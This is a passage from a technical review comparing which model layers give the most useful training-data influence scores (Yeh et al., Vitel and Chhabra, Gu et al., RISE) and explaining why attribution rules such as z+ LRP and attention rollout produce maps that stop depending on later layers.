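| Toxicity, RoBERTa | 0.001 / 0.003 | −0.001 / 0.006 | −0.030 / 0.033 | −0.038 / 0.030 |

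On the toxicity task, removing the proponents chosen at the embedding layer lowered the prediction by 0.100, almost eight times as much as removing those chosen at the last layer. On both toxicity and AG News with BERT-Small, Yeh and colleagues found that removing 10 examples chosen by embedding scores had more effect than removing 100 chosen by last-layer scores. Influence functions and another older method, both applied at the last layer, did about as badly as TracIn did at that layer.

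This test is demanding because it checks the scores against the results of actually retraining the model without the examples. It also takes a lot of computation. The toxicity experiment took 48,000 training runs, and the MNLI experiment took 19,800 runs of more than five hours each on a specialised processor. The samples were therefore small, with 40 test comments for toxicity, 100 stories for AG News and 30 sentence pairs for MNLI. The standard deviations were at most 0.007 for the BERT-Small results and 0.026 for MNLI, so the embedding layer's advantage on these three tasks is far too large to be noise from retraining.

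The BERT-Small results, however, provide little evidence about the effect of depth. The version that Yeh and colleagues link to has only two layers, so its embedding layer is close to the output. The MNLI results are better evidence because they come from BERT-Base, which has 12 layers, and the embedding gradients still identified influential training examples.

The gain was smaller for RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT. Removing the proponents chosen by embedding scores lowered the prediction by 0.030, while removing those chosen by last-layer scores raised it by 0.001. Yeh and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the standard deviations are about 0.015, so if the two errors are independent, the difference is only about one and a half times its own standard deviation. For the variant with ten positions, the ratio is about two. Every method had little effect on RoBERTa, perhaps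 because its predictions depend less on any 100 of the 50,000 training comments. In that case, it would be hard to tell good scores from bad ones with this test.

Yeh and colleagues also used the scores to correct mistakes. They took 40 comments that the toxicity model had misclassified with low confidence, removed the 50 strongest opponents of each, and retrained the model. This fixed the mistake 73 percent of the time with embedding scores, compared with 33 percent for influence functions at the last layer. Retraining without removing anything fixed it 30 percent of the time, so the last-layer scores contributed almost nothing. They also tried keeping the 200 strongest opponents but blanking out the word with the most negative score in each, which fixed 70 percent of the mistakes. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.02 percent in either case.

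### How much word matching explains

Since the embedding score only counts shared words, word overlap alone could explain part of its success. To check this, Yeh and colleagues built a score that multiplies g · g′ from the last-layer formula by TF-IDF similarity, a standard measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. This score uses the model's errors but compares the texts without any of the model's layers.

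This score also beat the last layer on toxicity and AG News with BERT-Small. For proponents, its effect was 67 percent of the embedding layer's on toxicity and 54 percent on AG News. Counting shared words therefore provides a good part of the embedding layer's advantage on these two tasks. This makes sense because an insult or the name of a sports team often determines the label.

On MNLI, word overlap had almost no effect, at −0.004, while the embedding layer reached −0.198. A single "not" can reverse the relation between two sentences, so texts with nearly the same words often have different labels. This difference in scores is the study's best evidence that the gradients bring information down from the later layers, although it is also the result with the fewest test examples.

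### Texts with few words in common

Two texts that share no tokens have a TracIn-WE score of exactly zero, even if they mean the same thing. Yeh and colleagues reply that BERT and similar models add a start and an end token to every text, so any two texts share at least these. The gradients at these two tokens depend on the whole text. The similarity at these tokens was 1.15 for the pair about the annoying man and a reworded version of the pair about boring books, which share almost no words. It was −0.05 for the annoying man and the pianist.

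A test of this idea on toxicity used only the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with each test comment, and kept the embedding layer frozen during training. Removing proponents changed the prediction by −0.018 with embedding scores and −0.006 with last-layer scores. When the start and end tokens and other frequent tokens were excluded, the embedding scores stopped working, and the change was 0.003. Using only the start and end tokens gave −0.008, so punctuation and other common words seem to help too.

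These effects are small, and they depend on freezing the embeddings. When the embedding layer was trained normally, no method found influential comments among those with little overlap. Removing the comments identified as proponents even raised the prediction slightly. Yeh and colleagues suspect that normal training makes the embeddings of similar words less similar, so that learning about one word no longer carries over to another. If so, comments that share few words may have little influence on each other in this model, and a method can ignore them with little loss.

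The frozen version also raises a problem for the argument from cancellation. Weights that never move have an infinite cancellation ratio, like the bias in the linear example, so by that argument the frozen embedding layer should have been the worst choice. TracIn's derivation doesn't apply either, because no training step changed those weights. The embedding scores still did better than the last-layer scores. They must have measured how similarly the model processes texts, which may also explain much of their success in the other tests.

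### Classification and generated text

All of these results concern models that classify text into a few classes. Yeh and colleagues did not test generative tasks, and they note that their findings about cancellation in the last layer may not hold for models that generate text, or when only the last layer is trained. They tried letting synonyms match to make the scores less dependent on identical tokens, but this did not help much.

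Many generative models reuse the embedding table as the output matrix, which scores every vocabulary entry. Training on a text therefore produces a gradient at every row, including the rows of words that don't occur in it, so the reduction to shared words works only for the part of the gradient that passes through the input.

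## Retests of layer choice on larger language models

Yeh and colleagues got their best training-data influence scores from the embedding layer, but in models that are small by current standards. Vitel and Chhabra retested the choice of layer on RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B, which has over 60 times as many weights as BERT-Base. They conclude that middle layers are usually a better choice. However, Vitel and Chhabra were looking for examples that a developer should delete from the training set, while Yeh and colleagues were looking for the training examples behind a single prediction.

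### Filtering out wrong labels

The retest used eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection that includes judging sentiment, grammaticality and whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each task, Vitel and Chhabra took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20 percent of the labels. They trained the model on this data, scored every training example by its influence on 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30 percent, and retrained. They then measured the retrained model's accuracy on 500 test examples, over ten random seeds.

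Of 4,500 examples, 900 have wrong labels, and the filter removes 1,350. The researchers' upper bound was a perfect filter, which would remove all 900 and 450 correctly labelled examples. For a lower bound, they removed 1,350 at random, which leaves about 20 percent of the remaining labels wrong.

They compared six groups of weights: the embedding layer, four equal blocks of attention layers, and the classification head, which turns the last hidden state into a class. They trained only the head and some small matrices added beside the attention weights with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed.

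The researchers shrank the embedding table to the tokens that occur in each task, so that the gradients take less computation. This should not affect the comparison, because absent tokens add nothing to any score.

They also froze the embeddings and computed their gradients after training. This matters more, because TracIn's derivation does not cover weights that stay fixed during training. The attention blocks, by contrast, contain weights that were trained on the wrong labels. It is unclear how much freezing hurt the embedding layer's scores, because Yeh and colleagues got useful scores from frozen embeddings, and the classification head did poorly in the retest even though it was trained.

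Vitel and Chhabra used three main scores. One was TracIn at a single checkpoint. The second was the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which ignores their lengths. The third, DataInf, is a cheap approximation to influence functions. Leaving out scale factors, it computes

DataInf = g · g′ − average over z of (g · z)(z · g′),

where g and g′ are the gradients of the training and validation examples, and z runs over the gradients of all training examples. The second term is large when both gradients point in a direction that is common in the training data, so agreement in that direction counts for less. It also requires comparing training examples with one another, which was too expensive at the embedding layer. DataInf often did best in the retest, but nobody knows how it would have done on embeddings.

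### Cancellation hardly predicts accuracy

The embedding layer did have the least cancellation. Its ratio was 2.2 in RoBERTa-Large, compared with 8.5 to 10.5 for the other groups, and 3.5 in Mistral, compared with 15.6 to 20.5. Since the embeddings were frozen, these ratios must use the update the embeddings would have received.

For individual embedding weights in RoBERTa-Large and Llama, the median ratio was 1, the lowest possible value, probably because many words are rare. If only one training text contains "parliament", the row for that word receives a single gradient, and no other gradient can cancel it.

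Low cancellation is a poor guide to choosing layers in general. If it made influence scores better, accuracy after filtering should fall clearly as the cancellation ratio rises, but the rank correlation between the two ranged only from −0.3 to 0.3 across the layer groups of three models. When the results were split by scoring method, the correlations ranged from −0.4 to 0.3, and many were not statistically significant. The most negative ones came from embedding scores in RoBERTa-Large, so the guide may have some merit there.

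Vitel and Chhabra point out that a ratio for a whole layer can hide strong cancellation at single weights. Suppose a layer has two weights, and two training examples produce the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The lengths of the gradients add up to about 6.32, and their sum, (6, 0), has a length of 6, so the layer's ratio is about 1.05. But the gradients cancel completely at the second weight, so its own ratio is infinite.

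### Theorem 5.1

The paper's Theorem 5.1 states that adding a weight with extreme cancellation can widen the gap between the scores of a mislabelled example and a correctly labelled one. For an invented instance, let the mislabelled example have a gradient of −1 at weight θ and −2 at weight ω, and let the correctly labelled one have gradients of 3 and 2. The cancellation ratio is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 at θ and infinite at ω. The effect of adding ω depends on the validation example:

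| Validation gradient at θ and ω | Scores from θ alone (wrong label, right label) | Scores from both weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1, 3 | −3, 5 |
| 1 and −1 | −1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| 1 and −3 | −1, 3 | 5, −3 |

In the first row, adding ω doubles the gap from 4 to 8. In the second row, it makes the two examples indistinguishable. The third row also has a gap of 8, but the order is reversed, so a filter would remove the correctly labelled example. The theorem uses the absolute difference between the scores, so this case also counts as better separation.

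The theorem therefore shows that high-cancellation weights do not always make scores worse. It does not establish how often they help, and Vitel and Chhabra note that the gap shrinks in some cases. Their proof also assumes that at least one validation example has gradients that agree in direction at the two weights, which they describe as typical.

Cancellation might help find wrong labels. Two similar texts with opposite labels push many of the same weights in opposite directions. These weights barely move, but their gradients show that the labels disagree, so a method that ignores these weights could miss a wrong label.

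### The best layers in each model

To compare layers, Vitel and Chhabra counted how often filtering with one layer led to higher accuracy than filtering with another, on the same task and seed. These are the win rates for TracIn, with scores averaged over the validation examples. The blocks are quarters of the attention layers, from first to last:

| Weights | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
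|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, top 10 positions | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Embeddings, shared words | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Embeddings, full gradient | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Block 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Block 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Block 3 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Block 4 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

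In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, the first layer beats the last in every column, despite the paper's title. The first layer also beats the last with cosine similarity, although in Qwen the two are practically tied at 0.19 and 0.18. The retest's new finding is that the first half of the attention layers often does as well as the embeddings or better.

The second and third rows should be identical, because words that don't occur in both texts contribute nothing to the full dot product. They differ by 0.11 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama, so the implementation must treat them differently, perhaps in how it handles padding or special tokens. A difference of about 0.1 between layers is therefore weak evidence for preferring one layer.

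The scoring method also changes which layers work best. In RoBERTa-Large, the strongest combination was DataInf on layers 18 to 23, the last quarter of the model, while TracIn did best on the embeddings. In Mistral, DataInf did best on layers 8 to 15, closely followed by layers 0 to 7. In Qwen, the best combinations were DataInf on layers 0 to 13 and cosine similarity on layers 7 to 13.

In Llama, no layer gave a better average score than random removal, although DataInf on layers 4 to 7 tied with random removal. TracIn on the classification head did much worse, with 65.2 percent accuracy on the question-answering task QNLI, compared with 76.7 percent for random removal. Filtering failed to beat random removal even though some filters caught a large share of the wrong labels. A filter that removes 1,350 examples must also discard at least 450 correct ones, which may have included examples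 the model needed.

Vitel and Chhabra suspect that this is because Llama has only 16 layers. In a follow-up, they used only the LoRA matrices that had caught the most wrong labels, which were in layers 8 and 9. Three of the resulting filters had a slightly better average rank than random removal, but the ranks varied widely between tasks. Choosing those matrices also required knowing which labels were wrong.

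### Averaging, ranking and voting

All of these comparisons depend on how one combines the scores from 500 validation examples. Averaging, the usual method, lets a few large scores outweigh many small ones. Suppose a mislabelled training example gets scores of −1, −1 and 10 from three validation examples, and a correctly labelled one gets 1 from each. The averages are 2.7 and 1, so a filter that removes the example with the lower average discards the correctly labelled one, even though two of the mislabelled example's three scores are negative.

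Vitel and Chhabra propose two alternatives, Rank and Vote. Rank has each validation example rank all training examples and adds up the ranks. Vote has each validation example give k votes to its lowest-scoring training example, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. It then removes the training examples with the most votes. In the invented case, with one vote per validation example, the mislabelled example gets two votes and the other gets one. The main experiments used k = 30.

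Voting transformed the results for the classification head in Mistral. With TracIn scores, it rose from rank 12 to rank 1:

| TracIn on Mistral's classification head | QNLI | SST-2 (sentiment) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 71.0% | 74.1% | 68.6% |
| Ranking | 72.3% | 70.6% | 69.5% |
| Voting | 83.8% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| Random removal | 76.9% | 80.8% | 73.2% |

The head was worse than random removal on all three tasks with averaging, but came within about four points of a perfect filter with voting. Most of this improvement must come from the votes rather than from ignoring validation examples that the model gets wrong, because ranking also ignores those examples and hardly helped here.

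Eleven combinations of method and layer share rank 1, so the rise to that rank is less impressive than it sounds. After voting, the choice of layer made little difference to TracIn and DataInf in Mistral. Accuracy on QNLI ranged from 82.1 to 84.4 percent across all layer groups, compared with 71.0 to 82.5 percent after averaging.

Voting generally made cosine similarity worse in Mistral. For layers 8 to 15, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 88.9 to 76.4 percent. Cosine similarity already removes the effect of gradient length, so voting had less room to improve it.

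### The noise detection rate

Retraining for every layer, method and seed takes a lot of compute, so Vitel and Chhabra looked for a way to predict the result with less. Their noise detection rate is the share of all mislabelled examples that the filter removes. If 720 of the 900 wrong labels are among the 1,350 removed examples, the rate is 80 percent, and only 180 of the 3,150 remaining labels are wrong. Random removal gives a rate of about 30 percent.

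With averaged scores, the rate correlated with accuracy after retraining at 0.4 to 0.7. With voting, the correlation was 0.7 to 0.8 in RoBERTa-Large and, for TracIn and DataInf scores, 0.8 to 0.9 in Mistral. In Llama it stayed at 0.5 to 0.6, and for cosine similarity it was only 0.2. The rate is a far better guide than the cancellation ratio, but a researcher who relied on the rate alone would still sometimes choose the wrong layer.

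The rate can also be measured only when the wrong labels are known, as in a dataset with deliberately flipped ones. Choosing a layer on such a dataset before applying the method to real data could help, if the same layer remains good at finding natural mistakes. Even perfect detection doesn't guarantee the best accuracy. On CoLA, a test of grammaticality, some influence filters for RoBERTa-Large left part of the noise in place and occasionally led to higher accuracy than the perfect filter.

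### How far this contradicts the 2022 study

A training example can strongly affect one prediction while barely changing average accuracy. Yeh and colleagues measured the first effect, and the retest measured the second. For instance, if a training comment about lazy summer days determined how a toxicity model classified one similar comment and affected nothing else, a good explanation of that classification would have to include the training comment, even though a filter for the whole dataset could safely ignore it.

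The studies agree that averaged or single scores from the last layer are poor. They disagree about cancellation, and the retest has much broader evidence on that question. Their findings about the embedding layer conflict less than they appear to, because the main transformer tests in 2022 compared embeddings with the last layer. A middle layer that beats both does not contradict those results.

Voting also does not make the last layer any better at explaining single predictions. With only one test example, there is only one voter, and its votes give the same order as its scores. The improvement in Mistral came from combining the votes of hundreds of validation examples, which someone explaining one prediction doesn't have.

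Yeh and colleagues left open whether their results apply to models that generate text. Vitel and Chhabra tested this with Qwen and Mistral on three sets of instructions about grammar and maths. They checked whether the training examples with the highest influence scores for a test instruction belonged to the same category as that instruction. Early layers consistently gave weaker results, the last layers usually did too, and layers around 20 to 24 generally gave the best. This is evidence against using early layers for generative tasks, but the test only measures whether the scores recover categories, and a training example can share a category with a test instruction without having affected the model's answer to it.

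### A middle layer that ignores wording

Developers also use influence scores to choose data for further training. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) found in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* that small changes in the wording or layout of validation examples can lead to a very different choice of training data, even though the task has not changed.

They look for a layer with large gradients that vary little when the wording changes. They write five versions of each validation example and compute

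score of layer l = μ(l) − 0.7 · σ(l),

where μ is the average length of the layer's updates and σ measures how much the updates differ between versions of the same example. Both are standardised across layers. A layer whose update length is 2 standard deviations above average and whose variation is 1 above average gets 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. It loses to a layer with 1.5 and 0, which gets 1.5.

The highest-scoring layers were between 12 and 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, all after the first third. Gu and colleagues suggest that shallow layers encode more local information about words and syntax. Wording could affect scores computed from embeddings, because replacing a shared word in a validation example removes its term from the sum in the shared-word formula.

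The researchers tested the method by choosing 5 percent of a large pool of instructions for each of five benchmarks and training on it. They measured stability as the number of examples that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. Two selections of 100 examples that share 60 therefore overlap by 60/140, or 43 percent. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average overlap between selections for different wordings was 56.4 percent using one layer's gradients, 49.1 percent using TracIn over all layers, and 48.2 percent using LESS, a similar method that compresses the gradients. Average benchmark performance was 47.2 percent using one layer's gradients and 46.4 percent using LESS. The full method also uses text similarity, which raised overlap to 58.3 percent and performance to 47.8 percent.

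The evidence for layer 15 in particular is weak because it comes from one model and one benchmark. Gu and colleagues selected data separately with every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B, trained on each selection and tested on the knowledge benchmark MMLU. Their score peaked around layer 15, among layers with good benchmark results. Averaging the five best layers improved on using one by about 0.2 points in both models.

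Using one layer did not save time in computing gradients either. The new method took 20 hours for this step at one checkpoint, while LESS took 70 hours for four, or 17.5 hours per checkpoint. The overall reduction from 74.1 to 21.4 hours came from using fewer checkpoints.

### The case for the output head

Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution and Valuation*, argue for the opposite end of the model. Their method, RISE, uses the output head, which turns the last hidden state into scores for the whole vocabulary. At one position, the gradient at the head is the product of two vectors,

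gradient = r ⊗ h,

where h is the last hidden state and r is the predicted probabilities minus 1 at the correct token. A forward pass supplies both, so RISE never has to go back through the other layers. This is a real saving in computation, which an early-layer gradient cannot offer.

Ran and colleagues chose the head mainly because its gradients are large. In OLMo-32B, the squared length of the gradient there was up to 27.8 times the average for a transformer layer. But large gradients may cancel, which was Yeh and colleagues' objection to the last layer. Ran and colleagues accept that size alone does not make a gradient useful. They add that hidden states distinguish examples well in the last layer and are more uniform in the middle layers. However, how well hidden states distinguish examples follows a U-shaped curve across layers, which gives no clear reason to prefer the last layers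 to the first.

Unlike TracIn at the last layer, RISE scales r and h to a standard length at each position, so a token that the model predicts badly cannot dominate just because its error is large. RISE also adds a second comparison, which passes r through the output vectors so that errors on words with similar output vectors count as similar. For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", adding this comparison moved "Feline dozing on coverlet" from sixth to fourth place among seven candidates.

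The output head of a language model also gives more information than a two-class classification head. If a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9, r is (−0.1, 0.1). For any other example, r is a multiple of that vector, so it shows only the direction and size of the model's error. In a language model, r has an entry for every token, so it also shows which other tokens the model gave probability to. The GLUE tasks in the retest all had two classes, which may be why the head did so badly on them but so well in language modeling.

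One test was to find training texts that contained a planted trigger, "Howdy!". In Pythia-6.9B, RISE scored 0.998 on a measure of retrieval accuracy where 1 is perfect, while TrackStar, a method that uses gradients from the whole model, scored 0.795. On separating financial from medical texts, TrackStar scored slightly higher than RISE, 0.925 to 0.909. On finding good texts among junk, RapidIn, another gradient method, scored 0.854 and RISE 0.830. RISE still had the highest average over the three tasks, because TrackStar scored only 0.476 on finding good texts and RapidIn only 0.475 on finding the trigger.

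Ran and colleagues also trained Pythia-1B on 5,000 texts that RISE picked from a pool of 50,000, 10 percent of which were good. Of the texts RISE picked, 87.6 percent were good, compared with 65.1 percent for TrackStar. The model became much better at predicting good text, but its score on a science test was 26.6 percent, about the same as before training. The main experiments compare RISE with other methods rather than with the same method at other layers, so they show that the output head can work well, but not that it is the best place to measure.

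### Testing layers on single predictions

The studies favour different parts of the model, but they also ask influence scores to do different jobs:

| Study | Purpose of the scores | Measure | Favoured layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Explain one prediction | Change in that prediction after removal and retraining | Embedding layer |
| Vitel and Chhabra | Remove wrong labels | Test accuracy after removal and retraining | Mostly the first half of the attention layers |
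| Gu and colleagues | Choose instructions for a task | Stability under rewording, benchmark scores | Middle layers |
| Ran and colleagues | Find texts of a known kind, choose training data | Retrieval accuracy, results of further training | Output head |

Only the first of these studies measures whether the examples found by a layer actually changed the prediction, and its largest models were about the size of BERT-Base. The claims that gradients at the embedding layer explain an individual output, and that middle layers explain it better, are therefore still untested on larger models.

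Such a test is feasible, since the settings that Vitel and Chhabra compared on Mistral add up to more than 5,000 retraining runs. One could take 40 test predictions, find the strongest proponents and opponents of each prediction with each of six groups of layers, and retrain ten times without each set, for a total of 4,800 runs.

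## Attribution rules whose maps stop depending on later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that several popular attribution methods produce saliency maps that hardly change when the network's later layers change. A saliency map colours each pixel or word of an input by its attribution. People usually read it as an explanation of the whole model, which is a mistake for these methods because their maps in effect explain the early layers. The maps also carry no label saying so, whereas a training-data influence score from one layer comes with the name of that layer.

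### Layer-wise relevance propagation

These methods work backwards from the output, like backpropagation of gradients, but replace the derivative with their own rules. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the neurons one layer down. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way until all the relevance has reached the input. The total stays the same at every layer.

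Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and an output of 2, which is the sum of 3 from one input and −1 from another. The plain LRP rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions, so the inputs get 3 and −1. A common variant, the z+ rule, counts only positive contributions, so the first input gets 2 and the second gets 0. Intermediate versions multiply the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. The z+ rule is the case where α = 1 and β = 0.

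In networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the plain rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. The z+ rule behaves differently because it drops the negative contributions.

Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation also use the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues tested them alongside several versions of LRP and five methods that modify the backward pass in other ways. PatternAttribution multiplies each layer's weights by an estimate of where the signal lies in the data. Deconv, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad remove negative or small values from the gradient during the backward pass, and DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input. The tests used three convolutional image classifiers: a six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

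### Products of non-negative matrices

With the z+ rule, going back through a layer means multiplying the relevance by a matrix Z that has no negative entries. For a network with n layers,

map = Z(1) · Z(2) · … · Z(n) · r,

where r is the relevance at the output.

In an invented network with two neurons in each layer, the first neuron passes 85 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below it and 15 percent to the second. The second neuron passes 20 percent to the first neuron below it and 80 percent to the second. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, it is split (0.85, 0.15) one layer down and about (0.75, 0.25) two layers down. If it starts at the second neuron, the splits are (0.20, 0.80) and (0.33, 0.67). Each layer mixes the relevance further, so the split depends less and less on where the relevance started.

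Sixt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, which dense layers meet, a long product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix is a single column c times a single row γ, so

map = c · (γ · r).

The part in brackets is a single number, so the map shows the same pattern c whatever r is, and the later layers can only scale it or flip its sign. Programs normally rescale a map before displaying it, which hides any change of scale. The pattern comes mostly from the layers nearest the input, because their matrices are at the left end of the product.

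Negative entries can prevent this. If the first neuron in every layer passes down (1, −1) and the second passes down (1, 1), two vectors that start at right angles stay at right angles.

### Cosine similarity convergence

To measure how far a method has converged, Sixt and colleagues replace the relevance at a late layer with each of two random vectors in turn and pass each one back as usual. They then compute the cosine similarity between the two results at every earlier layer, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence (CSC). A value of 1 means the two results point in the same direction, so nothing in the late layer can change the pattern below it. In the invented network, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) start with a similarity of 0, which rises to 0.41 after one layer, 0.70 after two and more than 0.999 after twelve.

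On 200 images with five random vectors each, every method except plain LRP and DeepLIFT converged to a similarity of at least 0.99, although LRP with α = 5 converged less strongly in VGG-16. Convergence did not require a deep network, since the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer one.

Changing the class being explained also made almost no difference to the maps from the methods that converge. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class, using SSIM, a measure of image similarity that is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

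A map like this can't explain why the network answered "cat" instead of "dog". It may still be useful when the class hardly matters. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features are enough to predict the diagnosis.

### Why DeepLIFT is an exception

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns one into the other as they pass through a layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. Since they changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the loss of negative values causes the convergence.

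Giving negative contributions more weight in LRP helps only partly. The commonly used version with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50. The maps become noisy at values high enough to avoid convergence.

Another proposal uses the plain rule for the final dense layers and an αβ rule for the convolutional ones. With this combination, randomising VGG-16 changed the map, but mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, while the details within each region stayed the same. The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50. A third remedy subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result depend more on the class, but the underlying long matrix product is as close to rank one as before.

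### Attention rollout

Transformers have a popular method with the same weakness. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to estimate how much of each input token reaches each position in the higher layers. For every layer, it takes the attention matrix A(l), averaged over the heads, in which row i gives the weights that position i puts on all positions. In its usual form, it averages this matrix with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of the residual stream that runs past the layer, and multiplies the results:

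rollout = Â(L) · … · Â(2) · Â(1), with Â(l) = ½ · A(l) + ½ · I.

The formula leaves out the MLPs, the normalisation, the values that the attention heads copy, and the output scores. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) treats rollout as a close readout of how attention routes information, but notes that rollout does not depend on which class scores highest.

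Every Â(l) is non-negative and each of its rows adds up to 1, so the rows of the product tend to become alike. Suppose there are two tokens and the attention rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) at every layer. Averaging with the identity gives (0.85, 0.15) and (0.2, 0.8), the same proportions as in the invented network above. The first entries of the two rows differ by 0.65, and each further layer multiplies this gap by 0.65, so after n layers it is 0.65ⁿ. After 12 layers, the gap is about 0.006, and the rows are (0.574, 0.426) and (0.568, 0.432).

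The last layer can barely change the result. After 11 layers, the first token's share is 0.575 in one row and 0.566 in the other. The twelfth layer can only average the two rows, so the first token's final share stays between those values whatever the layer attends to. If we instead change the first layer so that both positions put 90 percent of their attention on the second token, the first token's share falls to about a third.

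### Rollout with real attention

Real attention matrices differ between layers and inputs, so the factor by which the gap shrinks also varies. A layer in which every position attends almost entirely to itself hardly shrinks it. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured the gap in small transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and other clinical variables, with one token per variable. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It is 0 when all rows are identical, and it equals 0.65ⁿ in the two-token example.

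| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient of the rollout |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.00076 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 |

The coefficient roughly halves with each layer, as it would if every position attended to the same variables, because then only the averaging with the identity would keep the rows different. Depth made little difference to prediction quality, so the convergence reflects how rollout multiplies matrices more than any improvement in the deeper models.

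Even after convergence, the common row still reflects training, since it was clearly uneven in the trained models and nearly uniform in untrained ones. But rollout's ranking of all 72 variables was almost uncorrelated with a gradient-based ranking, although the two agreed on about half to three quarters of the top six. Biccari and colleagues present rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, and say that it is not a faithful attribution for the complete model.

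Language models that generate text have a causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. With this mask, the attention rows in the two-token example become (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6). After 12 layers, the second position's own share is 0.8¹², or 7 percent, and the first token gets the other 93 percent just because it comes first.

Real models have limited depth, so they may not follow this pattern. In *AtMan*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model that takes images and text. They found large artefacts at the last two image patches rather than at the start, and suggested that the causal mask may be responsible. In either case, a token's position can affect its score regardless of its content.

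### The parameter-randomisation test

Replacing a model's trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes should expose maps that don't depend on the later layers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The cascading version randomises the layers successively from last to first, while another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest trained. For a linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so changing the weights always changes the explanation.

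Guided Backpropagation failed this test in 2018, partly because a bug in the original code kept its maps identical as the early layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues found the bug, but with their own implementation the map still did not change when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. The z+ methods and PatternAttribution also failed, with an SSIM close to 1 even after several convolutional layers had random weights.

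Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. Their simplest argument is that random noise gets an excellent score, because two maps of unrelated noise have a very low SSIM. A method can therefore improve its score by being noisier, and gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise.

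Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, no later layer can, so the patch should score near zero whether or not the later layers are random. Skip connections, which run past a layer as the residual stream does, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that had changed only a little. The same must hold for a transformer when only one of its layers is randomised.

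In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of VGG were given random weights, while a modified version of LRP removed much of the outline. By Binder and colleagues' reasoning, removing the outline is not enough reason to choose the modified version, because some of the outline may belong in the map.

The strongest evidence for these rules is an occlusion test on three image networks. The test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and tracked how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

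Both results can be right. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and covering it lowers the score for its class. A map that only shows where the object is, using features from early layers, will therefore do well in an occlusion test even if it looks the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues give a similar explanation for why so few people noticed the problem. Photographs with both a cat and a dog would be a better test, since a good map for "dog" should pick out regions whose removal lowers the score for "dog" more than the score for "cat".

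Binder and colleagues still accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the map depends on the weights at all. Their objections also do little to explain the near-identical maps for different classes, because those maps were computed for two scores from the same unrandomised network.

### Rollout and LRP in language models

Rollout does poorly on Llama 3.1-8B, a recent language model. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the model 350 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and checked whether each method ranked the words of the answer above the rest of the passage. Rollout scored 0.147 out of a perfect 1, while random scores got 0.113. AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers that Edin and colleagues compared with GIM, scored 0.565. Lan and colleagues' own method, which looks for tokens that receive strong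 attention in layer after layer, scored 0.601.

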